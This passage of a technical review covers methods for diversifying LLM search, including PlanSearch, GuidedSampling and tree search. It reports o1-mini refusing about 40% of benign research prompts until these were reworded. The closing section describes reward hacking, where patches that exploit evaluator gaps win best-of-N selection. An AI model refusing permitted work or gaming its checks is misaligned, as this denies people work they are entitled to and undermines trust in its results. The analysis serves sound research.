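Larger groups produced only slightly more diverse ideas. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which implies that the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Dividing by group size makes larger groups look worse than they were, because each discussion produced one proposal regardless of how many agents took part. But the small increase still suggests that adding agents is a poor way to widen the range of ideas.

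Two changes to the discussion helped:

- **Writing first:** agents wrote down their own ideas before seeing anyone else's. These groups started with the most varied ideas.
- **Changing subgroups:** agents talked in small groups whose members changed each round. These groups kept up more critical exchanges later in the discussion, and their diversity recovered partway through.

The benefits may depend on the model. Most experiments used DeepSeek-V3, and the discussion structures ranked in the same order with GPT-5.1. With OpenAI's o1-mini, subgroups appeared to reduce diversity, but that comparison also changed the agents' roles.

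Chen and colleagues mainly compared groups with other groups, so their results do not show whether one model writing a list would have done better. When they checked their measure, the Vendi score, it matched the majority judgment of five doctoral students in 87% of comparisons between sets of proposals. This agreement supports using the score to measure how varied research ideas are, but the students did not count distinct strategies.

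The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents should see one another's work. Cui and colleagues found that seeing earlier answers helped, while Chen and colleagues found that working alone first helped. The difference may come from what the agents had to do with the work they saw. Agents told to avoid repetition have a reason to move away from earlier ideas, while agents writing a joint proposal have a reason to adopt them. Also, one study compared answers within a set, while the other compared the final results of separate discussions.

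### Choosing from the list

An agent can list several approaches, choose one and act on it. For the matplotlib bug, the prompt might be: "Before editing any code, list three different explanations for the fault and the fix each would require. Then choose one and carry it out." This list-then-act prompt requires only one attempt, but a wider list helps only if it changes the agent's choice.

In the earlier example, strategy A never works and B works 80% of the time, but the agent chooses B in only 5% of attempts. Suppose that, when prompted for a list, the agent includes both strategies in 90% of attempts and only A in the rest. If it then chooses from the list at random, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, compared with 4% without the list. If it still chooses A nine times out of ten when both are listed, it succeeds only about 7% of the time.

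The studies of lists leave this choice largely untested. In the mathematics study, each listed strategy came with a worked solution that coders could check for correctness, but an agent often has to choose before it knows whether a strategy will work. For the matplotlib bug, an agent that has not read the method that saves the figure might reasonably prefer to correct the display, so the list may be more useful after the agent has inspected the code. Some systems avoid the choice by solving the task separately with each listed idea, and search agents can try several first queries from one list.

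## Does choosing an idea before solving widen the search?

A system can solve the task separately from each idea and test the results, instead of picking one approach from a list. In one call, the model writes a short description of an idea. In a later call, it receives the task and the description and writes the solution. The solutions should then differ in their ideas rather than their wording.

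### Sampling in two stages

With z as the idea, the probability of a solution y to a task x becomes

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

Choosing an idea before solving widens the search only if the method makes the ideas more varied and the model follows the idea it receives. Suppose a model uses halving in 95% of its solutions to the handshake problem, and also proposes halving 95% of the time when asked only for an idea. Choosing an idea first would then make the arrivals solution no more likely to appear in ten attempts.

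One way to vary the ideas is to sample them at a higher temperature than the solutions. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 182 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Given ten attempts per problem, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B solved 55 problems with the method and 48 with ordinary sampling. However, its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) fell from 18.7% to 16.5% with the method.

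The extra solutions may not have used new strategies. In the programming test, the "ideas" were code comments, one for every one to three lines, so they described small steps. In mathematics, a small model gained just as much when both stages used the same temperature. Ahmed and colleagues compared greedy solutions to MATH problems and found that the method divided the work into finer steps without changing its substance.

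### How much depends on the plan

It makes sense to check whether the plan decides the outcome before searching over plans. Wang, Cassano and colleagues ran this check in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), using 75 LiveCodeBench problems that GPT-4o mini solved some of the time. The model wrote five plans for each problem and 25 programs from each plan.

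Once the plan was fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%. For example, if the model solves a problem 40% of the time, two of its five plans might nearly always work and the other three almost never.

A problem's overall success rate is the average over its plans, so it falls between the rates for the best and worst plans. Some movement toward the extremes is therefore unavoidable when success is measured for each plan separately, and the evidence lies in the size of the shift. Even a large shift does not prove that the good and bad plans used different strategies, because two plans could describe the same algorithm and one could get a detail wrong.

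In another test, the researchers took working programs from GPT-4o, had a model describe each one in ordinary language, and gave the descriptions to GPT-4o mini. Descriptions as short as 10 tokens clearly raised its accuracy. On many problems, GPT-4o mini could write the program once it was given an idea it had not found on its own.

### PlanSearch step by step

The simpler of the study's two methods, IdeaSearch, uses one call to write a plan and another to turn it into a program. Every plan comes from the same prompt, so the plans can repeat one another just as ordinary samples do.

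PlanSearch changes the prompt from plan to plan:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several observations, which are hints about how to solve it. It usually writes three to six.
2. The software forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty subset.
3. For each subset, the model reads the problem and those observations and derives new ones.
4. The software again forms every subset of at most two of the new observations. Each subset, together with the earlier observations behind it, is one leaf of a tree.
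5. For each leaf, the model writes a plan that uses all of its observations.
6. The model then supposes that this plan is wrong, criticizes it and writes a second plan.
7. The model turns each plan into pseudocode, an outline of a program, and then into Python.

With n observations, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 subsets of at most two observations, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. If each of those 11 subsets leads to four more observations, the tree has 11 × 11 = 121 leaves, and the model writes two plans per leaf, or 242 in total. Three observations at each step would give 98 plans, and five would give 512. Actual runs usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem.

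The subsets can lead to different strategies. In an invented example, a program has to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target. A model given only the observation that each number needs one particular partner might store the numbers in a lookup table and check for each partner. If the observation is instead that sorting the list makes it easy to raise or lower a sum, the model might sort the numbers and work inward from both ends.

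The method doesn't require all the observations to be true. Each of the 11 branches starts from a different subset of the four initial observations, so if one observation is false, seven branches still start without it. However, 242 plans may contain far fewer distinct strategies, since different hints can lead to the same algorithm.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to test variations in the parts of the method. Changing the maximum size of the subsets made little difference. A second layer of observations helped only with more than about 50 attempts, and the steps that turn observations into code added small gains.

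### Results from 2024

The main test used LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between methods is still useful:

| Model | Repeated sampling, pass@1 | Repeated sampling, pass@200 | IdeaSearch, pass@200 | PlanSearch, pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
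| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

For the first four models, IdeaSearch alone achieved half to four-fifths of PlanSearch's gain over repeated sampling. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing a plan in a separate call rather than from the tree of observations.

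PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On LiveCodeBench, it needed at least four attempts to show a clear advantage. Discarding programs that failed the few example tests supplied with each problem recovered much of this loss. With this filter, PlanSearch reached 77.1% after 20 submissions, about the same as after 200 without the filter.

The table compares equal numbers of programs, but PlanSearch used about 1,428 tokens per program and repeated sampling about 244. A developer could draw about 1,170 ordinary samples with the tokens needed for 200 PlanSearch programs. At equal token counts, PlanSearch did better only above about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven of its programs or 41 ordinary samples.

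The last row is most relevant to current systems because o1-mini was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It gained only half a percentage point. It may already have been considering several ideas within each attempt, but its score of 90.8% also left little room to improve.

The o1-mini test was also imperfect. The model at first refused about 40% of PlanSearch's requests, so the researchers reworded the prompts, removed the pseudocode step and sent the few remaining refusals to GPT-4o.

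### Did the programs use different ideas?

To measure variety, Wang, Cassano and colleagues sampled 40 programs per problem and compared every pair. GPT-4o mini described each program in ordinary language, then read both programs and both descriptions and answered whether the ideas were the same. The diversity score is

D = 1 − Σ_{i<j} S(c_i, c_j) / C(n, 2),

where S is 1 if the judge considers programs c_i and c_j to have the same idea and 0 otherwise. D is therefore the share of pairs with different ideas, although the paper's prose describes it the wrong way round. If 39 of 40 programs share one idea and the last uses another, D is 0.05. An even split between two ideas gives 0.51. When the programs fall into clear groups, D is the same as Simpson diversity.

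D rose with the relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200 across models and methods. The researchers took this to support their view that a wider range of ideas makes search more effective.

Part of the correlation could arise without any such effect. A relative gain depends on the starting score. o1-mini, at 69.5%, could improve by at most 44%, while a model that starts at 40% could improve by up to 150%. A model that usually succeeds may also write many similar correct programs, which would lower its D. PlanSearch could also strengthen the correlation by lowering pass@1, which raises the relative gain even if pass@200 stays the same. A stronger test would vary the number of ideas while holding the quality of a single solution constant, as Lee and colleagues did in mathematics.

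The judge is another weak point. It must answer yes or no, but its prompt doesn't define "idea", and the researchers report no comparison of its answers with human labels. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, by contrast, specifies three ways in which approaches can differ. D also includes failed programs, so a batch of varied mistakes can score highly.

The same study compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The base models usually had a lower pass@1 but often matched or overtook those versions as the number of attempts grew. They caught up in all three pairs of models on two sets of basic programming problems, but only in the DeepSeek pair on LiveCodeBench. Wang, Cassano and colleagues attribute the base models' gains to their greater diversity.

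Their hypothetical example shows why the overtaking alone is not proof. One model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first has a pass@1 of about 53% and the second about 13%. After 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67% because it has a reasonable chance on every problem. The example doesn't include how many strategies either model uses.

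### Adding one concept at a time

PlanSearch writes its plans without comparing them, whereas *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) shows the model its earlier ideas. The model names one theorem or concept that might help, then rereads the problem with the list so far and names a different one, until the list has K concepts or the model reports that it has no more to add. It then writes M solutions from each concept, without the other concepts in the prompt.

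With a budget of 100 solutions split evenly among K concepts, each concept gets M = 100/K tries. Suppose only one concept works, and each solution based on it succeeds 10% of the time. If K is 5, that concept gets 20 tries and has an 88% chance of producing a correct solution. If K is 20, it gets five tries and has a 41% chance. A longer list is more likely to include a useful concept, but it leaves fewer tries for each one. In the experiments, performance usually rose with K and then fell.

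Handa and colleagues also derive a condition for beating repeated sampling. Let p be the chance that an ordinary solution is correct, r the chance that a proposed concept is relevant, and g the smallest factor by which a relevant concept multiplies the chance of success. Let s be the chance that the model proposes an irrelevant concept but still solves the problem. The method does better if

(g × r − 1) × p + s > 0.

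It is therefore enough for r to exceed 1/g. If relevant concepts double the success rate, the method does better whenever more than half of the proposed concepts are relevant. If only 40% are, it can still do better, but only if solutions based on irrelevant concepts succeed often enough to make up the difference.

This condition is about whether a single solution succeeds. It would hold for a model that always proposed the same helpful theorem, so it can't explain a benefit from variety.

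### What GuidedSampling gained

The researchers tested three open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-27B. They report an average pass@50 improvement of about 21.6% in the abstract but 16.0% in a figure caption. The gains on the four benchmarks average 12 percentage points, which matches the overall scores in the appendix of 60.2% for GuidedSampling and 48.2% for repeated sampling.

They also had Qwen2.5-32B name the main concept in each solution and counted the distinct names per problem:

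| Benchmark | Concepts, repeated sampling | Concepts, GuidedSampling | Gain in pass@50, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.54 | 3.66 | 21.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 6.72 | 7.66 | 11.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.66 | 3.87 | 11.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.1 |

The number of concepts rose by about 18% on average. But MATH had the largest gain in pass@50 and the smallest increase in concepts. Naming a theorem may have helped the models write better solutions, or the method may have spread the attempts more evenly over concepts that the models already used.

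GuidedSampling's gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best K for each benchmark based on the same test results. Some of the gain on GPQA-Diamond may also come from spreading guesses over more options, since the benchmark is multiple choice.

The number of concepts is also a poor measure of the number of strategies. One MATH problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), its distance and direction from the origin. GuidedSampling's concepts included "Distance Formula", "Pythagorean Theorem" and "Polar Coordinate Transformation", which all describe much the same calculation for this problem.

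Two solutions can also share a concept but use it differently. Another MATH problem depends on how large the fraction (x − y) / (x⁴ + y⁴ + 6) can be. With repeated sampling, 892 of 1,000 solutions used the AM–GM inequality, which states that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. Handa and colleagues report that relying on it consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 solutions used the inequality, and others tried different theorems.

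But the inequality does work here. Applied to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4x, and similarly y⁴ + 3 ≥ −4y. Adding the two shows that the fraction is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 1 and y = −1. The failed solutions needed a better way to apply the theorem, which a list of theorem names might not supply.

The model also doesn't always follow the concept it receives. One programming task was to check whether any two numbers in a list were closer than a given threshold. The suggested concept was a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The model wrote a correct program, but it compared each number with all the earlier ones instead of using a Bloom filter.

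### Where GuidedSampling fails

GuidedSampling did worse than repeated sampling with Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval. Qwen proposed only 1.13 distinct concepts per problem on average, compared with 7.58 for Llama-3.2-3B. When Qwen used Llama's concepts instead, its pass@50 rose to 83.5%, above its score with repeated sampling. Qwen could therefore turn concepts into programs, and the main obstacle was finding them. A developer could use a different model to propose the ideas, as Wang, Chen and colleagues' study of added ideas also suggests.

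The method also lowered Qwen's pass@50 on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 98.9% to 95.7%. These questions rarely depend on a theorem or technique that the model can name in advance.

Choosing a final answer by vote removed most of GuidedSampling's advantage. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, it was more accurate than repeated sampling in three, tied in one and less accurate in four. Its average accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 32.8% for repeated sampling, but the whole difference comes from Llama's accuracy on HumanEval, which rose from 20.1% to 45.1%.

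### Newer reasoning models

These studies of mathematics and programming did not test idea-first search on any reasoning model newer than o1-mini. Handa and colleagues list GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models they did not try. The evidence on later models comes from open-ended tasks.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several open models with their reasoning modes on. They argue that sampling a plan first moves the variety from words to ideas but still depends on the model's token probabilities, which tend to concentrate on fewer options as models improve. Their method uses an external random number generator, like a roll of dice:

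1. The model names several decisions that will shape the response, such as a story's setting and narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists distinct options and the software picks one at random.
3. It lists options for each later decision in light of the choices so far, and the software picks again.
4. The model proposes several full plans based on these choices, the software picks one at random, and the model writes the response.

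The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, leaving out responses that fell below a quality threshold. They compared their method with simpler versions, using 128 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8:

| How the system chose the idea | Chat | Creative writing | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among options, one decision at a time | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| Model's own choice from the same kind of list | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
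| Direct request for each decision, with no list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| Random choice from a list of whole plans | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |
| Random choice, with each decision made separately | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |

A direct request is the closest of these to IdeaSearch. In chat, it produced about half as much variety as the full method. Giving the model a list to choose from did not help, because the model tended to pick options near the middle. An agent told to list several approaches and choose one might do the same, so choosing at random could widen what it tries.

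Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, the method also produced more diverse outputs as the models got better at following instructions, while ordinary samples became less diverse in chat and image generation. Asking a strong model to list options and then picking one at random may therefore work better than relying on its token probabilities.

These scores mostly reflect similarity between embeddings, and the tasks have many acceptable answers. In problem solving, choosing ideas at random would turn up hopeless ones as often as sound ones, which can lower pass@1.

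A small study of protein design comes closer to problem solving. GPT-5.5 wrote descriptions of proteins that might bind to each of eight targets, and another model turned the descriptions into structures. Geng and colleagues compared the shapes, rather than the descriptions, of the designs that passed a threshold for predicted binding. Their method gave the most varied set. For one target, it found designs that combined two kinds of folded structure, while designs from list prompting and verbalized sampling used only one. The binding scores were computer predictions, not laboratory results.

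## How do tree and beam search over plans work, and do the branches differ?

PlanSearch grows a tree of ideas and turns every leaf into a program, without scoring or pruning along the way. Most tree searches instead score partial solutions and use the remaining compute on the ones that look best. This can keep a bad first step from ruining an attempt, but it can also discard an unusual strategy before the model has developed it.

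### The parts of a search tree

A node is a point the search has reached, such as a partly written solution. A branch leads from a node to one possible continuation, and a node's depth is its number of steps from the start. An evaluator scores how promising each node looks. It can be a trained scoring model, a prompted language model or a set of tests. Pruning drops a node and everything that might have followed from it.

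Systems differ in how much they put into a node. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a node can hold all the reasoning so far, a single step, or a complete solution that each branch then rewrites. Small steps let the evaluator guide the search more flexibly, but they produce more branches and require more compute. Step size also affects variety, because two branches that each add one line of algebra will often share a strategy, while two that each hold a plan can differ in their main idea.

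### Beam search

Beam search began as a way to generate text. The software holds B partial texts, considers every possible next token for each, and keeps the B extensions with the highest total log probability. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains that the finished texts differ only slightly because most of them tend to extend a single highly rated beginning.

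The same procedure works for plans if an evaluator's score replaces the probability. Suppose an agent plans a fix for the matplotlib bug and keeps the two best nodes at each depth:

| Node | Depth | Plan step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Correct the display after loading | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Save the original value | 0.65 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Change the screen settings | 0.30 | No |
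| 1.1 | 2 | Halve the value in the display code | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 2 | Halve the value in a helper function | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2.1 | 2 | Store the original value in the saving method | 0.70 | No |
| 2.2 | 2 | Store the original value in a separate file | 0.40 | No |

The search holds two strategies after the first step, but after the second it holds two versions of the display correction and has dropped the strategy that works. A search that kept three nodes would have kept node 2.1, but only until the model proposed a third version of the display correction with a higher score.

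Diverse beam search divides the B texts into groups and penalizes each group for resembling the earlier ones. Group g keeps the extensions y with the highest values of

log p(y | x) + λ Σ_{h<g} Δ(y, Y_h).

Here Y_h is the set of partial texts in group h, Δ becomes more negative the more y resembles those texts, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The first group has no earlier groups to differ from, so it runs an ordinary beam search.

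In its simplest form, the penalty subtracts λ from a token's score each time an earlier group has chosen that token at the same step. Suppose three groups, each holding one text, choose the first word of a handshake solution. The log probabilities are −0.33 for "Each", −1.33 for "Every" and −4.33 for "Imagine", as in the earlier example at a temperature of 1. With λ = 2, the groups choose as follows:

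| Group | "Each" (halving) | "Every" (halving) | "Imagine" (arrivals) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −1.33 | −4.33 | Each |
| 2 | −2.33 | −1.33 | −4.33 | Every |
| 3 | −2.33 | −3.33 | −4.33 | Each |

All three groups begin the halving solution, because a penalty on words pushes the search to another wording first. The third group would begin the arrivals solution only if λ exceeded 4. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that λ values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most of their tasks and very high values could produce ungrammatical text. Their tasks were image captioning, translation and answering questions about images. They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, so their results are evidence about wording.

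The formula also allows penalties based on meaning. For example, a system could penalize any plan that a judge assigns to the same strategy as an earlier group's plan. In the matplotlib tree, with one node per group, a penalty above 0.15 would make the second group start from node 2. Each group extends only its own nodes, so the second group would then keep node 2.1. The judge would have to recognize a strategy from a half-written plan, which is probably harder than comparing finished solutions.

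### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had a language model both propose the steps and evaluate them. Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The search takes three steps, each of which replaces two numbers with one:

1. GPT-4 reads the remaining numbers and lists possible next calculations in a single response, which helps it avoid duplicates. One proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
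2. GPT-4 labels each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It does this three times per result, and the software combines the labels into a score.
3. The software keeps the five best results and repeats the process from each.

The researchers used 100 relatively hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
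| Chain of thought, vote over 100 attempts | 9% |
| Chain of thought, at least one of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one result kept per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, five results kept per step | 74% |

The first calculation explains much of the difference. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had made the game unwinnable after that step, and these attempts cannot go back and change it. The scores are dated, because the experiments used GPT-4 in May 2023. The method also needed a capable model, since it solved only 19% of the games with GPT-3.5.

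Different branches of this tree can contain the same solution. Calculating 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6, and so does making the same two calculations in the opposite order. These two attempts can take up two of the search's five places.

Yao and colleagues also tried a version in which each first-level node is a strategy. GPT-4 wrote five strategies for a question, voted for the best, wrote five solutions based on it and voted again. This method beat chain of thought by 90% to 86% on GSM8K and by 83% to 82% on StrategyQA, another set of reasoning questions. The small gains are unsurprising, because the first vote discards four of the five strategies before the model has tried any of them.

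### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a node it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to a neglected branch. At each node, it follows the child s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s)).

V(s) is the estimated value of the child, N(s) is the number of visits to it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The second term, weighted by w, is a bonus for children the search has rarely visited.

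Suppose the search has visited the start of the matplotlib task ten times. It took the display branch eight times, with an average score of 0.7, and the saving branch twice, with an average of 0.5. If w is 1, the totals are 0.70 + 0.54 = 1.24 for the display branch and 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 for the saving branch, so the search tries the saving branch next, despite its lower average. If w is 0.2, the totals are 0.81 and 0.71, and the search chooses the display branch again.

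The exploration bonus depends on how often nodes have been visited, regardless of their strategies. If nine of ten children are versions of the display correction, each gets its own bonus, so the search can end up exploring mostly that one idea.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted the method to agents. Their system, LATS, repeats six operations:

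1. **Selection:** it follows the formula from the start of the tree to a node without children.
2. **Expansion:** it samples several actions, usually five, carries them out and stores each result as a new node.
3. **Evaluation:** the language model scores each new node after seeing what the action did.
4. **Simulation:** the agent continues from the best-scored nodes until the attempt ends.
5. **Backpropagation:** the software updates the value of every node along the path with the final result.
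6. **Reflection:** after a failure, the model writes a note about its mistakes for use in later attempts.

In the third operation, a node's value combines the model's score with how often the model proposed the same action, on the theory that common proposals are more likely to be right. This may improve accuracy, but it also favors the agent's usual strategy.

The clearest test used HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent was GPT-3.5, and the baseline was ReAct, which prompts the model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. The agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct.

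| Method | Questions answered correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32 |
| ReAct, best of 50 attempts | 38 |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 42 |
| LATS with depth-first search | 42 |
| LATS without reflection | 58 |
| Full LATS, 50 attempts with five actions per expansion | 63 |

Repeating independent attempts helped very little, even with a reliable check to pick out a correct answer. Tree search did much better and kept most of its advantage without reflection. The gain was smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where LATS bought a fully suitable product in 19 of 50 tasks (38%), compared with 16 (32%) for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the successful branches used different strategies or only avoided an early error.

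### Search on live websites

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, best-first search, for agents that click and type on websites. The system keeps a queue of pages to explore and always takes the one with the highest priority. At each page, it samples 20 actions, counts how often each occurs and follows the five most common, so a rare action gets a branch only if fewer than five others are more common.

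The evaluator, GPT-4o, uses screenshots to label a page a success (1), a failure that is on the way to success (0.5), or a failure (0). The score is the average of 20 judgments. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks that involve images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena's 812 tasks, it rose from 15.0% to 19.2%.

Later systems have passed these scores. With the same underlying model, *WebOperator* (2025) reports 54.6% on WebArena, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree search in its comparison. It attributes the gain to its search design, which includes safer backtracking.

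Backtracking is easy when a node contains only text, because the software can reuse an earlier prompt, but an agent's actions also change things outside the prompt. A browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole website and replay every action that led to the chosen page. Replaying the actions adds time and works only if the site responds the same way on every run, as their simulated sites do.

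Some actions, such as placing an order, cannot be undone. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that recognizes such actions and stops the search from exploring them. They also suggest using search where software can reverse every action, as in much programming work. A coding agent can restore its files from a saved copy, but it cannot take back a message it has sent. Zhou and colleagues list the need to restore earlier states as a main limitation of LATS.

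### A chain or a tree of plans

An agent can avoid this problem by searching over plans before it acts. *MUTAGREP* (Khan, Farhadi and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming tasks that require functions from a large code repository. Each node in the search tree is a complete plan, and each step of a plan has a short description and a list of repository functions or classes that might carry it out. To extend a node, GPT-4o edits the plan, and the software looks up matching functions for the new steps. Nothing runs until the search has chosen a plan and GPT-4o has turned it into code.

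The researchers compared this tree with a chain, in which each plan leads to only one edited version. They scored the code by the share of the reference solution's library functions and classes that it also used:

| What GPT-4o received with the task | Average tokens | Average score | Best of five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 250 | 32.2% | 42.3% |
| Plan from a chain of edits | 4,831 | 39.8% | 47.2% |
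| Plan from a tree of edits | 5,473 | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| The full repository | 121,262 | 49.9% | 58.7% |

The tree's plans were clearly more useful than the chain's, but the two methods differed in more than branching. The chain could only add steps and stopped after at most 20 edits, while the tree could also change, delete or reorder steps and could expand 80 plans.

In a separate test where both methods could only add steps, the tree also did better, but it ranked its plans by comparing them with the reference solution, which a real system would not have. The score does not measure whether a program works, and two programs can use the same functions for different strategies. The experiment therefore supports exploring several edits but does not show that the branches contained different approaches.

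### How often branches repeat one another

Studies that try to reduce the computation tree search needs give more direct evidence about repetition. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 nodes from search trees for GSM8K problems and sampled between two and ten next steps from each. Many of the steps were equivalent, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". When the researchers clustered the steps by embedding, the average number of steps per cluster rose linearly with the number sampled. This implies that each additional step was less likely to be new.

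Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, found similar repetition in trees whose branches are smaller questions about the problem. The model wrote four questions at each node. A small language model then grouped two questions if each implied the other, such as "How many pages did Julie read yesterday?" and a rewording of it.

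| Depth | Distinct questions out of four, GSM8K | Distinct questions out of four, ARC (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.55 |

Steps also repeat across distant branches. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that equivalent steps often appear in different sampled solutions, frequently at similar points, and that both good and bad solutions contain them.

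The usual remedy is to merge equivalent nodes. *Chopping Trees* (2025) does this before new nodes join the queue, so that the search doesn't extend the same idea twice. Wang, Song and colleagues give each merged node the highest score among its members, and their results show how much computing the duplicates had used:

| Search method on GSM8K | Accuracy and tokens, without merging | Accuracy and tokens, with merging |
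|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 82.4%, 2,470 | 83.6%, 880 |
| Beam search | 82.8%, 1,550 | 83.2%, 1,170 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8%, 10,700 | 84.5%, 3,030 |

For comparison, using a scoring model to choose the best of ten separate solutions reached 81.9% accuracy with 830 tokens. Without merging, best-first search used about three times as many tokens and gained half a percentage point. Merging removed most of those extra tokens, but accuracy rose by only about a point, so the reduction did not lead to many more correct solutions.

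Removing duplicate steps is also different from adding strategies. Nodes 1.1 and 1.2 in the matplotlib tree share a strategy but describe different edits, so a careful merging rule would keep both. Neither of the two studies with detailed measurements compared its branches with human labels of strategy. Wang, Song and colleagues came closest by having annotators label 400 pairs of steps as the same or different. After additional training, the embedding scores correlated well with these labels on GSM8K (0.88) and less well on the harder MATH problems (0.66).

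Lee, Park and colleagues also add up the probabilities of all the questions in a cluster and use the total to guide exploration. The search therefore explores a question that the model generates in many wordings more than a rare one. This avoids duplicates but still favors the model's usual approach.

### Deciding how far to search

A search with a fixed budget has to divide it between more branches per node and more steps per branch. Koh and colleagues varied both on 200 web tasks. At a depth of one, going from three to five branches raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.0%. With five branches, going from a depth of one to five raised it to 37.0%. Both changes seem to help, although differences of a few points on 200 tasks could be chance. The settings stayed fixed throughout each search, so the test does not show when an agent should switch from adding branches to searching deeper.

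The system from Lee, Park and colleagues makes a simpler decision, which is whether to build a tree at all. It samples ten ordinary solutions and calculates the entropy of their answers,

H = −Σ q(y) log q(y),

where q(y) is the share of solutions that give answer y. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61. If the value is below a threshold, the system returns the most common answer. Otherwise it starts a tree search.

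With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, this method reached 86.0% with an average of 42 calls to the model. A vote over ten solutions reached 84.5%, and an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search reached only 82.5% with 128 calls. Skipping unnecessary searches saves computing, but if the ten solutions agree only because they share a flaw, the system stops when a different strategy would help most.

### When search exploits the evaluator

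A search returns whatever its evaluator scores highest, including answers that the evaluator overrates. Suppose that 30% of an agent's patches for a bug are correct and get a score of 0.9. Another 1% are wrong but exploit a gap in the evaluator, such as a test that checks only the picture on the screen, and get a score of 1. The rest score lower. If the system returns the highest-scoring of N patches, the chance that it returns a correct one is 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

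| Patches sampled | Correct patch returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | under 1% |

Drawing more samples helps at first because they are likely to include a correct patch, but eventually it hurts because they are also likely to include an incorrect patch that the evaluator scores highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall in best-of-N experiments, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N has this problem when the number of samples is large.

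Diversification can bring on the decline sooner. Suppose a technique raises the share of correct patches from 30% to 40%, but also raises the share that fool the evaluator from 1% to 5%. This helps if the agent generates only one patch, but with ten patches, the chance of returning a correct one falls from 88% to 60%.

Tree search gives the evaluator even more influence, because its scores also determine which nodes the model extends. Yet according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), most algorithms of this kind, including Monte Carlo tree search, are designed to maximize a fixed score without accounting for its errors.

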